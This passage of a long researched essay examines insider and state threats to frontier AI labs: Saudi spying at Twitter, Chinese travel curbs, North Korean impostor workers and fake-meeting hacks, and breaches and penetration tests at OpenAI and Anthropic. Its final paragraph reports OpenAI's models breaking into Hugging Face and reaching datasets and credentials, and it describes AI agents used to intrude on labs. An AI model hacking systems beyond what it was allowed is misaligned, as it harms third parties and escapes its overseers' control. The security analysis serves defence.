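After a trial of nearly three weeks in San Francisco, the jury convicted him on six counts in August 2022. Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) lists two counts of wire fraud or conspiracy, two of money laundering, one of falsifying records and one of acting as a foreign agent. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024 the appeal court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the trial court had used an outdated method to calculate the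 victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).

He left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for the false invoice, because he had written it in Seattle but prosecutors had tried him in California. The ruling did not affect the other counts.

Saudi Arabia wanted information about its critics, so the case is weak evidence of how a state would steal AI research. It does show how cheaply a state can buy an insider. By prosecutors' figures, the watch and the transfers cost $242,000 in total. A nationality screen would have missed Abouammo, who was American. His job put him in regular contact with prominent people in the region, and AI labs now have employees in similar positions, who negotiate with foreign ministries and state-backed companies.

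Twitter's size also mattered, because an official with one helpful employee there could ask about any of its users. Large AI companies hold their users' conversations and could attract the same kind of request, whether or not they employ most of the top researchers.

### Relatives and passports

A government can pressure a citizen abroad without sending anyone to threaten him. It can refuse to renew his passport, question his parents, or offer a relative a job that it can later take away. It can also wait until he visits and use an exit ban to stop him from leaving the country. A researcher may learn of the ban only at the airport on his way back to work.

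China widened its powers to impose exit bans on September 15, 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that the new restrictions on citizens include exit bans for people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. A Chinese citizen who works at an American lab and flies home to see his parents could be stopped from leaving. Labs should plan for this risk, although the known cases of travel limits on AI staff involve only people who work for Chinese companies or founded companies in China.

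The defense center's database lists no spy since 1990 whose main motive was coercion, but it leaves out people living in the United States who hold only a foreign passport. People who give in to threats also have good reason to keep quiet, so investigators may never learn of them.

Pressure can increase after someone accepts an offer, as it allegedly did for the Korean engineers at CXMT. A recruit is in a weak position to refuse demands if he has already broken the law at home, or if he has moved his family to the new country and depends on his employer for their housing and schools.

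### China's limits on its own AI staff

China treats its own AI researchers as possible sources of leaks abroad. In March 2025, the authorities reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States because they worried about data leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans.

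Bloomberg's sources said that by May 2026 travel advice had become a requirement for some, with founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needing official approval to go abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times article that carried the report, added that the authorities choose people for their individual importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but rarely on people at private firms.

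Chinese officials were also worried about Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The government ordered Meta to undo the deal and reportedly barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while it investigated.

In September, China extended its travel limits to the families of certain AI and chip executives. Their spouses and children now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources didn't know whether this applied to everyone already under the travel rules. An executive whose spouse and children stay behind has a strong reason to return.

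These limits probably make China's recruitment harder. Reuters' sources said in 2023 that some Chinese scientists abroad wanted to keep "one foot in China, one foot out," and Chinese chip companies sometimes offered them jobs at overseas operations. A researcher who now takes a post in Beijing may not be able to leave again. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that recent returns to China might turn out to be "one way journeys." Engineers who want international careers may also leave China earlier, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

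The evidence for the various kinds of state pressure and recruitment differs a lot in strength.

| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| A Saudi official paid a Twitter employee for information on dissidents | Jury verdict, upheld on appeal | Proven in court |
| Chinese programs recruit experts trained at leading foreign universities | Government documents, advertisements and one recipient named on a university website | Well documented, but no proof of theft |
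| China limits foreign travel by private-sector AI staff | Unnamed sources in two Bloomberg reports, months apart | Credible, without official confirmation |
| Talent programs bring frontier labs' secrets to the Chinese state | Warnings by US officials; Ding's application to a Shanghai program after the charged copying had ended | Unproven |
| States force frontier lab employees to steal by threatening relatives | General warnings; neither the Ding nor the Alfozan prosecution rests on such a threat | Unproven |

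### What suspicion costs

The US Justice Department responded to Chinese recruitment with the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage that began during Donald Trump's first term. Axios reported in 2023 that the government had closed the campaign after critics accused it of racial profiling and cases against scientists fell apart. The Cardozo Law Review study had found racial disparities in earlier prosecutions. Nick Marro, a China analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told Reuters that efforts to stop leaks through recruitment risk becoming "ethnically-charged witch hunts."

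Fear of investigation deters some recruitment. Reuters' sources said that some Chinese scientists with foreign citizenship or residency avoided the programs because they worried about US investigators. But fear also discourages researchers from disclosing ordinary contacts. For example, a researcher might not report a paid lecture in Shanghai because a colleague lost a job over something similar, and a recruiter who knows about the lecture could then threaten to reveal it. The recruiter could not make that threat if the lab treated such lectures as routine and asked staff to report them.

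Excluding people by country of birth would do far more harm. If the 3,000-person lab in the screening example dismissed its 600 employees from countries known for industrial espionage, almost all of the people it lost would be honest. If one in ten of the honest ones then took a job in their country of birth, about 60 researchers would take everything they remembered there, most without breaking any law, which is about as much as those countries' governments could hope to achieve through their own recruiters.

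A birthplace rule would also exclude the scientists who had turned the recruiters down, and in the *Science* study they were stronger on average than those who accepted. An American lab with such a rule would lose strong researchers whom China had failed to recruit.

### A short list and a large employer

Concentration makes researchers easier to find. Qiming's recruiters advertise for people with senior posts at large companies, and they can easily pick out the best by looking for those who work at frontier labs. Beijing's proposed program would have 1,000 places, enough for about one in 21 of the 20,900 people on Zeki's list, though it also covers other fields.

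When fewer people know a method, a recruiter also has fewer chances to find someone who will pass it on. In the earlier insider calculation, 50 people know a method if one lab has it and 250 if five do. If each of them has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 39% with one lab and 92% with five. The advantage of having one lab disappears if the state recruits there more intensively and raises each person's chance of agreeing to 5%.

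Large employers are also more likely to hear about it when a foreign service approaches their staff. The table gives the chance that at least one contacted employee tells the lab, assuming the service contacts 1% of the lab's staff in a year.

| | Each person has a 10% chance of reporting it | Each person has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lab of 3,000, with 30 approaches | 96% | 45% |
| Lab of 600, with 6 approaches | 47% | 11% |

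One report is enough for a lab to warn everyone else. Five small labs could do as well as the large one if they shared their reports, but otherwise about half of them would receive no report, even when staff are fairly willing to talk. Trust matters as much as size in this example, since a large lab whose employees expect to become suspects does slightly worse than a small one whose employees don't.

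This complicates RAND's advice that labs at its fourth security level should require staff to report relationships and follow strict travel rules. These rules work only if staff believe that reporting a worrying phone call will bring help. A researcher whose right to live in the United States depends on his job may doubt that, since he could lose both by reporting the call.

A large lab can make its promise of help more believable. It can employ immigration lawyers, give staff an adviser who doesn't report to the security team, and lend them empty laptops for trips home. It can also pay for parents to visit instead. At $5,000 per employee, yearly visits for 600 employees' parents would cost $3 million, a small expense for a company with billions in cash. A thirty-person startup with six such employees would spend $30,000, which it could probably afford too. Neither company could do anything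 about an order that stops the parents from leaving, so the researcher would need a government's help.

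## North Korean job applicants and fake recruiters

North Korea has thousands of workers who use stolen or invented names to get remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly for the wages, whereas China's talent programs recruit people who use their real names. North Korean hackers also pose as recruiters, investors or old friends to trick real employees into running malicious software. Hiring checks can stop the fake applicants but not the hackers, who target people the company has already hired.

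### Jobs under false names

An impostor abroad needs a helper in the United States. The employer sends a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, and the helper keeps it running there while the impostor controls it remotely. A home that holds several such machines is called a laptop farm. The security firm CrowdStrike, which worked on the case with the FBI, said the helpers solve physical, financial and legal problems that the workers can't solve from abroad, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

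North Korea's government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what the workers earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). CBN's *DOJ Breaks Up North Korean Scheme that Stole Nearly $1 Billion* reported that the US Treasury estimates the scheme brought in more than $800 million in 2024. US officials have cited individual earnings of up to $300,000 a year. Even if every worker earned that much, bringing in $800 million would take about 2,700 workers, so the FBI's description of "thousands" is plausible.

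UN Security Council resolutions ban North Korea from exporting labor. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, cited them in October 2026 when her government sanctioned two companies and two North Korean financial brokers, according to Information Age's *Fake IT workers*.

The table lists the main US actions from October 2024 to October 2026. It draws on Justice Department announcements from June 2025 and October 2026, Help Net Security, and a client note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

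| Date | What the authorities did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Searched eight sites in three states | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices |
| June 2025 | Charged a group in Massachusetts that included two New Jersey men | More than 100 employers, over 80 stolen identities, more than $5 million in revenue |
| June 2025 | Searched 21 sites in 14 states | About 137 laptops |
| November 2025 | Won guilty pleas from five men (four by Crowell & Moring's count) | More than $15 million in forfeitures |
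| April 2026 | Sent two New Jersey men to prison for nine years and nearly eight years | $5 million for North Korea |
| September 2026 | Searched more than 40 homes in Texas | About 187 laptops and remote-control devices |
| October 2026 | Charged 14 people in Ohio and arrested two of them | More than 70 employers in 17 states and Washington, D.C.; about $3 million |

The men sentenced in April 2026 appear to be the two charged in June 2025. The longer of their sentences is about nine times the length of the one Linwei Ding received for stealing Google's trade secrets.

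The Massachusetts and Ohio schemes brought in about $50,000 and $43,000 per employer, which is only a few months' pay for a software engineer. This is probably because many of the impostors didn't keep their jobs long or because prosecutors could trace only part of their pay. The two schemes earned about 1% of what the Treasury estimates such schemes earned in 2024 alone, so the court cases cover only a small part of the problem.

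The FBI says the North Koreans now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose less in any one raid. The number of devices seized per site is consistent with this. It fell from about nine in October 2024 to six or seven in June 2025 and fewer than five in September 2026. The counts include different kinds of equipment, so the trend is rough.

### What they take besides wages

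An impostor who only wants a salary may still take secrets. The FBI says these North Korean workers almost always copy data, because most of them must record their screens to account for their working day. At an AI lab, the recordings would show every document and chat message the worker opened. The FBI doesn't say whether anyone in North Korea searches the recordings for valuable research.

The case closest to AI research involves a California defense contractor that develops equipment using AI. Prosecutors in the Massachusetts case say that between January and April 2024, someone working with the group abroad accessed the company's laptop and files containing technical data under US arms-export controls. The case shows impostors can reach sensitive technology, but the contractor isn't a frontier lab, and prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention model weights or training methods.

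Some workers steal money. Prosecutors in Georgia charged four North Koreans over the theft of more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from an Atlanta company and a Serbian one. The two men who allegedly took it had been in their jobs for about nine and 15 months. By then their employers trusted them with projects that gave them access to the money. A background check when they were hired wouldn't have revealed the alleged thefts that came later.

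Some North Korean hires make threats after losing their jobs. The FBI has reported death threats against former managers and their families, and threats to publish company data unless the company pays.

North Korea would probably have less use for a stolen algorithmic secret than for stolen weights, but it could sell either.

### How many get through

North Korean applicants can get jobs even if very few of their applications succeed, because they submit so many. The security company Recorded Future studied one group that used at least 22 invented people and submitted up to 60 applications a day, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*. The group appears to have got into at least 10 organizations. At 60 applications a day for 250 working days, it would submit 15,000 a year. If one in a thousand succeeded, it would get 15 jobs.

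*Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports a count by another security company, Material Security, which found 2,429 fake applicants over a year. About 1,100 of them reached an interview, and 27 reached onboarding, the stage at which a new employee receives accounts and equipment. Reading applications therefore stopped only about half of them, and about 2.5% of those who got an interview reached onboarding. The count leaves out any impostors Material Security failed to recognize, who were the most likely to have been hired.

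Interviews are also getting less reliable. Recorded Future found applicants pasting the interviewer's questions into ChatGPT and reading the answers aloud, sometimes including the mistakes. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Nisos, another security firm, infiltrated a North Korean cell that relied on AI in interviews and on a US laptop farm.

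The base-rate problem is much smaller for identity checks on applicants than for the search for thieves on a lab's staff. Suppose a check catches 80% of impostors and wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants. If one applicant in 100 is an impostor, 45% of those flagged will be impostors. If half of applicants are impostors, 99% of those flagged will be. The hiring startup Endorsed claims that half of remote IT applications now show patterns of North Korean fraud (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). The share of actual impostors is probably lower, since many honest remote workers show some of the same signs, but the check would be useful even if the share were a tenth of that.

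Unlike polygraph examiners, employers also have a good second test. They can ask a flagged applicant to come to an office with a passport.

The FBI still warns that aggressive checks are unusually likely to harm legitimate employees and reject qualified applicants. It advises against relying on lists of suspicious names, which can also hurt the people whose identities the North Koreans stole. Nationality is a poor guide to identifying impostors, as it was with thieves. Most impostors in the US cases posed as Americans, and three at an Australian health company posed as Chinese, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*.

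### Whether a frontier lab has hired one

None of these cases identifies a frontier lab, or a company that supplies one, as an employer of a North Korean impostor. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Justice Department didn't name the employers in the Ohio case, and a lab that found an impostor might not disclose it. The Massachusetts scheme placed workers at many of the 500 largest US companies, so neither size nor a professional hiring department is enough to keep impostors out.

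There are reasons to expect fewer fake workers at frontier labs. Research jobs require demanding technical interviews, often with people who know the applicant's former colleagues, and a worker who mainly wants a steady wage can get one elsewhere with less scrutiny. These reasons apply much less to contractors, support staff and ordinary software jobs. An impostor in one of those jobs could still read a lab's secrets if its internal files were open to everyone, and Zorz reported that some companies where fake workers reached onboarding let any new account open sensitive files.

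### Which hiring practices matter

The scheme depends most on remote work, because without it the scheme would need someone who could do the job in person. The second most important factor is that employers ship laptops. If new employees had to collect their laptops in person and show the same identity document they used when applying, a helper couldn't simply receive a package. The helper could still collect a laptop in disguise, but would have to do so for every job, in front of someone who could compare their face with the photo on the document.

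An in-person interview is not a reliable check on an applicant's identity. According to the Ohio indictment, as reported by VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*, people overseas told a helper to hire an actor to attend one. Another fake employee avoided appearing on camera by submitting a form supposedly signed by a psychologist. The FBI says paid helpers have taken drug tests and given fingerprints in a worker's place. Employers therefore need to check that the person who came to the interview is the person doing the job. Requiring work in an office does this without any special procedure, since the actor would have to come in every day and do the work.

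Contractors are harder to check because another company stands between them and the lab. The two New Jersey men set up shell companies with websites to make the workers look like employees of real American businesses. According to the FBI, North Korean workers also pass some of their work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, so the person doing the work may be neither the person the client interviewed nor a North Korean. A lab that checks its own staff carefully but accepts a supplier's word about the supplier's staff is easier to infiltrate through the supplier.

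Referrals usually make hiring safer because an employee vouches for the applicant. But one of the men in the Georgia case recommended a "Peter Xiao" to his Serbian employer, which hired Xiao. Prosecutors say Xiao was another of the four North Koreans. A referral is useful only if the employee who makes it has a known identity and has met the applicant. Many AI researchers have studied or worked together, so referrals should be more reliable in AI research than in most remote software work.

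Concentration has little direct effect on the number of impostors hired. Suppose each vacancy attracts ten fake applications, and one in a thousand succeeds. A lab with 1,000 vacancies a year would hire ten impostors, and so would 20 startups with 50 vacancies each, between them. If working in an office cuts the success rate tenfold, the total would be one in either case. A few office-based labs are therefore safer than many small remote firms, mainly because of the offices. Twenty startups that each work in a single room would be just as safe, and perhaps safer, because the founder who interviewed an applicant would notice if someone else showed up for work, while interviewers at a large lab may never see the new employee again.

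Large labs have some advantages once an impostor has been hired. They can afford staff to look for remote-control software and odd logins, and they can divide their files so that a new employee can reach only a few. But fast growth makes it harder to vet applicants well, and Anthropic added about 11 people a day in the first nine months of 2026.

### Fake recruiters and fake meetings

The FBI alert *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) gives the best account of how the hackers work, in a scheme the bureau calls FaceStealer. The hackers take over someone's messaging account, read the old conversations and invite that person's contacts to a video call. The meeting page is a copy of Zoom or Teams that the hackers control, and it plays a secretly recorded video of the account's owner. The impostor then reports a sound problem and suggests a fix,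 which installs software that lets the hackers into the target's computer. They also record the target and use that video to fool the target's own contacts.

Recruiting is only one of the pretexts attackers use. The FBI mentions invitations to catch up, work together or discuss investments, and Tom's Hardware's *FBI disrupts North Korean FaceStealer campaign behind $5 billion Binance hack* also mentions job offers. The software company JFrog advises people to open interview assignments only on an isolated machine, never on a work laptop.

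The hackers mostly want cryptocurrency, and the FBI says they have stolen more than $400 million of it in 18 months. In several cases they waited months, or more than a year, after getting into a computer before taking the money. So a lab that finds no sign of theft soon after an employee's computer is infected can't assume that nothing will follow.

In March 2026 one of these deceptions led to malicious code running inside OpenAI. The target was Jason Saayman, who maintains Axios, a free software library that many programs use to exchange data over the internet. According to his account, reproduced by Willison (2026), the hackers posed as the founder of a company, copied the founder's likeness and the company, and invited him to a convincing online workspace. Tom's Hardware describes this as an approach about a job, but Saayman does not mention a job in the passage Willison quotes. After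 a fake Teams meeting, the hackers took over his account and published two tampered versions of the library, which programmers download about 100 million times a week. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

During the few hours the tampered library was available, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. The job had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, really come from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or its intellectual property. It blamed its own settings, which, among other things, let the job use newly published packages without a waiting period.

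The hackers didn't need to deceive anyone at OpenAI, and nothing suggests they were targeting it. Merging labs would do little against this kind of attack, because every lab depends on much of the same free software. OpenAI could bring in outside investigators and replace its certificate quickly, which a small lab might have found harder.

### Few, famous and often courted

FaceStealer's victims tend to be prominent. The security company Arctic Wolf counted 677 targets in 58 countries, and more than 80% were founders or top executives, according to Network Security Magazine's *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto*. This is partly because founders of cryptocurrency companies can move large sums themselves. But the hackers have also begun making fake videos of well-known people from public photographs and recordings, and there are plenty of both for a researcher who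 gives conference talks.

Hackers can also move from one victim to the next more easily in a small profession. Suppose each victim's accounts list 200 other researchers, chosen at random from the 20,900 on Zeki's list. After 100 victims, the hackers could approach about 62% of the profession through someone familiar. If the profession were ten times as large, they could reach only 9% this way. Real contact lists overlap because colleagues know the same people, so both shares would be lower. The victims' old messages would also help the hackers write to a researcher as a friend would.

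Researchers who receive many offers have less reason to suspect any one of them. If checking an approach takes ten minutes, someone who gets 100 genuine approaches a year would need about 17 hours to check them all, while someone who gets four would need 40 minutes.

Fake recruiters also benefit from the secrecy of job hunting. An employee may report contact from an apparent spy, but one who is thinking of joining a rival probably won't ask the lab's security team whether the rival's recruiter is real, so the lab gets no early warning. The lab could offer to check any recruiter's identity without telling managers who asked, though staff would have to trust that promise.

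Concentration also makes some fake recruiters easier to catch. If a caller claims to represent one of five large labs, the researcher probably knows someone there and can ask them through a phone number or account they already trust. A caller who claims to be starting an unknown company is much harder to check, and the current wave of spinout labs makes that claim believable.

The damage depends heavily on which computer the researcher uses for the call. At a lab that bans personal devices for AI research, as RAND's third security level requires, a researcher who takes the call on a personal computer may lose private messages and contacts, but not code. Founders of spinout labs are more exposed because they resemble the people the hackers already pursue, need to talk to investors they have never met, and may well keep the company's code on the laptop they use for those calls.

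## Breaches and security spending at large and small labs

A lab with 5,000 employees can afford much better protection than a spinout founder who keeps the company's code on a laptop, but it also has more accounts, contractors and software to secure.

### What size can buy

Suppose a lab of any size needs $100 million a year for overnight monitoring, supplier checks and a team that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, the program would cost about 0.3% of its annual revenue, or about $19,000 per employee. A spinout lab of 30 people would pay $3.3 million per employee for the same program, so it would buy a much smaller one.

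OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to publish security budgets or counts of security staff for their AI work. Even less is public about Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two startups founded by former OpenAI leaders. Senior appointments are one visible sign of investment in security. By mid-2024 OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board and on a new safety and security committee, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carried a New York Times report. A leading lab can evidently attract senior security officials, but the appointment doesn't show how many engineers protect its systems.

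The evidence on ordinary businesses is better. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), ran from August to December 2025 and covered 2,112 businesses.

| | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
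| Reviews the security risks of its immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Large firms prepared more for breaches but also reported more of them. Of the large firms, 76% had a formal breach response plan, compared with 21% of micro firms, and 84% had trained their staff or raised staff awareness, compared with 19% of all businesses.

### Why large firms report more breaches

The survey's definition of a breach or attack includes failed attempts, so a firm that recognized and deleted a fraudulent email can count as having had one. Phishing, which uses fake messages or websites to trick staff, is by far the most common type. Larger firms have more employees who might receive such a message.

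Criminals also have more reason to target well-known companies, because impersonating a company works better if the victim has heard of it. In the survey, 47% of large firms reported that someone had impersonated them or their staff, against 12% of businesses overall. The gap was narrower for phishing, which 63% of large firms and 38% of all businesses reported.

Small firms may also miss more attacks because, as DSIT notes, they may have less sophisticated monitoring. This alone could produce the difference in the first row of the table. If 90% of the large firms that had an attack noticed it, but only 60% of the small ones did, the true share of firms attacked would be 77% in both groups.

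For AI labs, a more useful measure is how often outsiders got into a firm's files or networks. In the survey, 3% of large firms and 1% of all businesses reported such an intrusion, so a large firm seems about three times as likely to suffer one as a typical business. But if a lab of 300 people split into ten labs of 30, each with a 1% risk, the chance of an intrusion at one or more would be almost 10%. If all ten held the same secrets, a thief would be more likely to get them after the split.

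This comparison is rough. Only 155 large firms took part, so 3% represents about five of them. The top size band starts at 250 employees, so it groups Google with a startup that has grown quickly. Most of the incidents were also minor, and the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach was £0 overall and £30 among medium and large firms. A foreign intelligence service could steal a training method without disrupting anything, so the victim might report no cost or never discover the theft.

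### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In April, executives told the staff about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

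The public learned of the theft about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people spoke to reporters anonymously. Other labs may also have chosen not to disclose breaches, so the known cases are a minimum.

Being small wouldn't necessarily have protected OpenAI, since a startup probably holds its technical discussions in a single chat channel. Compartmentalization could have limited what was stolen at a company of any size.

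Anthropic's most serious known breach involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on April 7, 2026, but kept from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. A small group from a private online forum was using it the same day, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. One member worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, relying on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

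When Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, the group still had access. Its members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems, according to The Next Web. Using a model is also less serious than copying its weights, because a lab can revoke a user's access but has no way to take back copied weights.

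Anthropic's size probably hurt here. A bigger lab hires more contractors and has more partners testing its models, and one dishonest person among them was enough. A startup that showed its model only to its own staff would have avoided this problem, but fewer people would have been looking for the model's flaws.

Some leaks are accidental. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished items publicly accessible, including research papers and a draft announcement of Mythos. The company blamed "human error," MediaPost reported. Later that month, Anthropic also exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Neither leak is known to have included model weights. Anthropic made both mistakes within weeks of each other despite having billions of dollars, so money doesn't prevent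 simple errors. Releasing new products this quickly also creates many chances to make them.

### What small teams of testers could reach

Two security tests in autumn 2026 give better evidence of how hard it is to break into a leading lab, because the attackers later described what they had reached.

In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that they reached OpenAI's private code. The team was far smaller than the ten people RAND assumes for a crime syndicate.

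In October, AI agents run by the startup Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting agency DOGE, was taking part in a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Its researchers had first spent several days trying to get through Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

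The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Anthropic said the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or model weights.

Anthropic's size seems to have helped it respond. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had ended the access the same day. It also switched off the vulnerable software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. But by then the testers had read the messages. A real spy could have kept copies, and ending the access wouldn't have made any methods described in the messages secret again.

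Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral also sells cyber services to the US government, so it gains from a dramatic result, but Anthropic confirmed the main facts.

Both tests suggest that AI has made attacks cheaper. In the earlier example based on Varian's model, the thief gave up because effort cost him twice as much as it cost the lab. If AI agents cut his cost to half the lab's, he keeps attacking.

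Labs can use the same agents to look for their own weaknesses. A frontier lab has an advantage because it can use its newest model before outsiders can. A spinout lab has to buy access to a released model, and attackers can buy the same access.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

As of December 2026, no lab or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's private weights. In the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the October test at Anthropic, outsiders read what employees wrote but didn't get the models. This fits the view that weights are easier to guard than ideas.

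The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that three thefts had all stayed secret.

A stolen model would not necessarily appear in public. The Washington Times (2024) described a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The story came from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who had heard it from an insider, so it is thirdhand. But the reasoning is poor regardless of who held it, because a state that stole a model for its military or its hackers would have good reason to keep it secret.

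Distillation gives Chinese companies a cheaper way to copy some of what a more capable model can do, by training their own model on its answers. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation can't reproduce the whole model, and it doesn't work on models that outsiders can't use, but it gives competitors less reason to risk stealing the weights.

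In a February report, Anthropic described more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It later added defenses and said early evidence suggested these had cut data collection by 90% to 99%. Unnamed sources then told The Information that the restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, toward OpenAI, whose defenses they considered looser. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this, and Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.

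If the sources are right, this is an example of thieves moving to a less protected lab when a better protected one shuts them out. Anthropic's defenses would then have protected Anthropic but done little to slow the Chinese companies, because OpenAI's model was nearly as useful to them.

### Spinout labs

Most of the known intrusions happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, but spinout labs aren't necessarily safer. Outside testers and reporters focus more on famous companies, and a startup with nobody watching its systems at night may not notice an intruder. The best-documented allegation at a younger lab is xAI's claim that one engineer admitted taking its entire source code.

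A small lab has some security advantages. It has fewer contractors, and if it hasn't released a model, nobody can distill it. It also uses less outside software. If each outside product gave attackers a 0.1% chance of a way in each year, a lab with 200 products would have an 18% chance of an intrusion through one of them, while a startup with 30 would have a 3% chance. If the large lab's supplier checks halved the risk from each product, its chance would still be about 10%.

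These advantages shrink as a spinout grows, often faster than its defenses improve. A startup that raises a billion dollars can rent thousands of chips within months and train a valuable model on them, but it needs longer to hire a security team and learn what normal activity on its network looks like. RAND warned in its study of model weights that if AI improved rapidly, adequate protection would require investment to start immediately. Google, unlike any spinout, had decades to build its defenses before it had a frontier model to guard.

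A spinout can narrow the gap by copying the cheapest parts of a large lab's security program. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, costs little if they find few. The spinout can also keep its code off laptops and limit who can read about its most valuable methods, which is easier with thirty employees than with five thousand. It can't easily pay for round-the-clock monitoring, so it depends more on its suppliers.

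### One supplier, several labs

Competing labs often rely on the same suppliers. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #192* that OpenAI and Anthropic both do most of their internal work on Slack. An Anthropic employee who resigned in September 2026 had criticized the company for discussing critical work on ordinary office messaging services. Anyone who found a serious flaw in Slack might be able to read both labs' discussions, however well each lab had protected its own software.

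The labs share computing suppliers too. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and warned in its IPO filing that the major cloud companies also compete with it. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, named as xAI in the earlier lawsuits. To run a model on rented machines, a lab has to put a copy of the weights on them. Encryption can reduce the danger, but the lab still depends partly on the security of a supplier that may be a rival.

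Even a company as large as Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, can fail to protect its customers. Its president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress in June 2024 about how Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems in a wide-ranging attack on US government networks.

Shared suppliers weaken one of the best arguments for having several labs, which is that a thief is unlikely to steal from all of them at once. In the earlier example of five labs with different secrets, the chance that all five lost them in one year was about one in three million. If all five also use the same supplier, and it has a 3% chance of exposing everything its customers hold, that chance rises to about 3%, nearly 100,000 times as high. The chance that at least one lab loses something rises only from 23% to 25%.

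In practice, supplier breaches usually expose only part of what the supplier holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many developers share models and data, and reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*.

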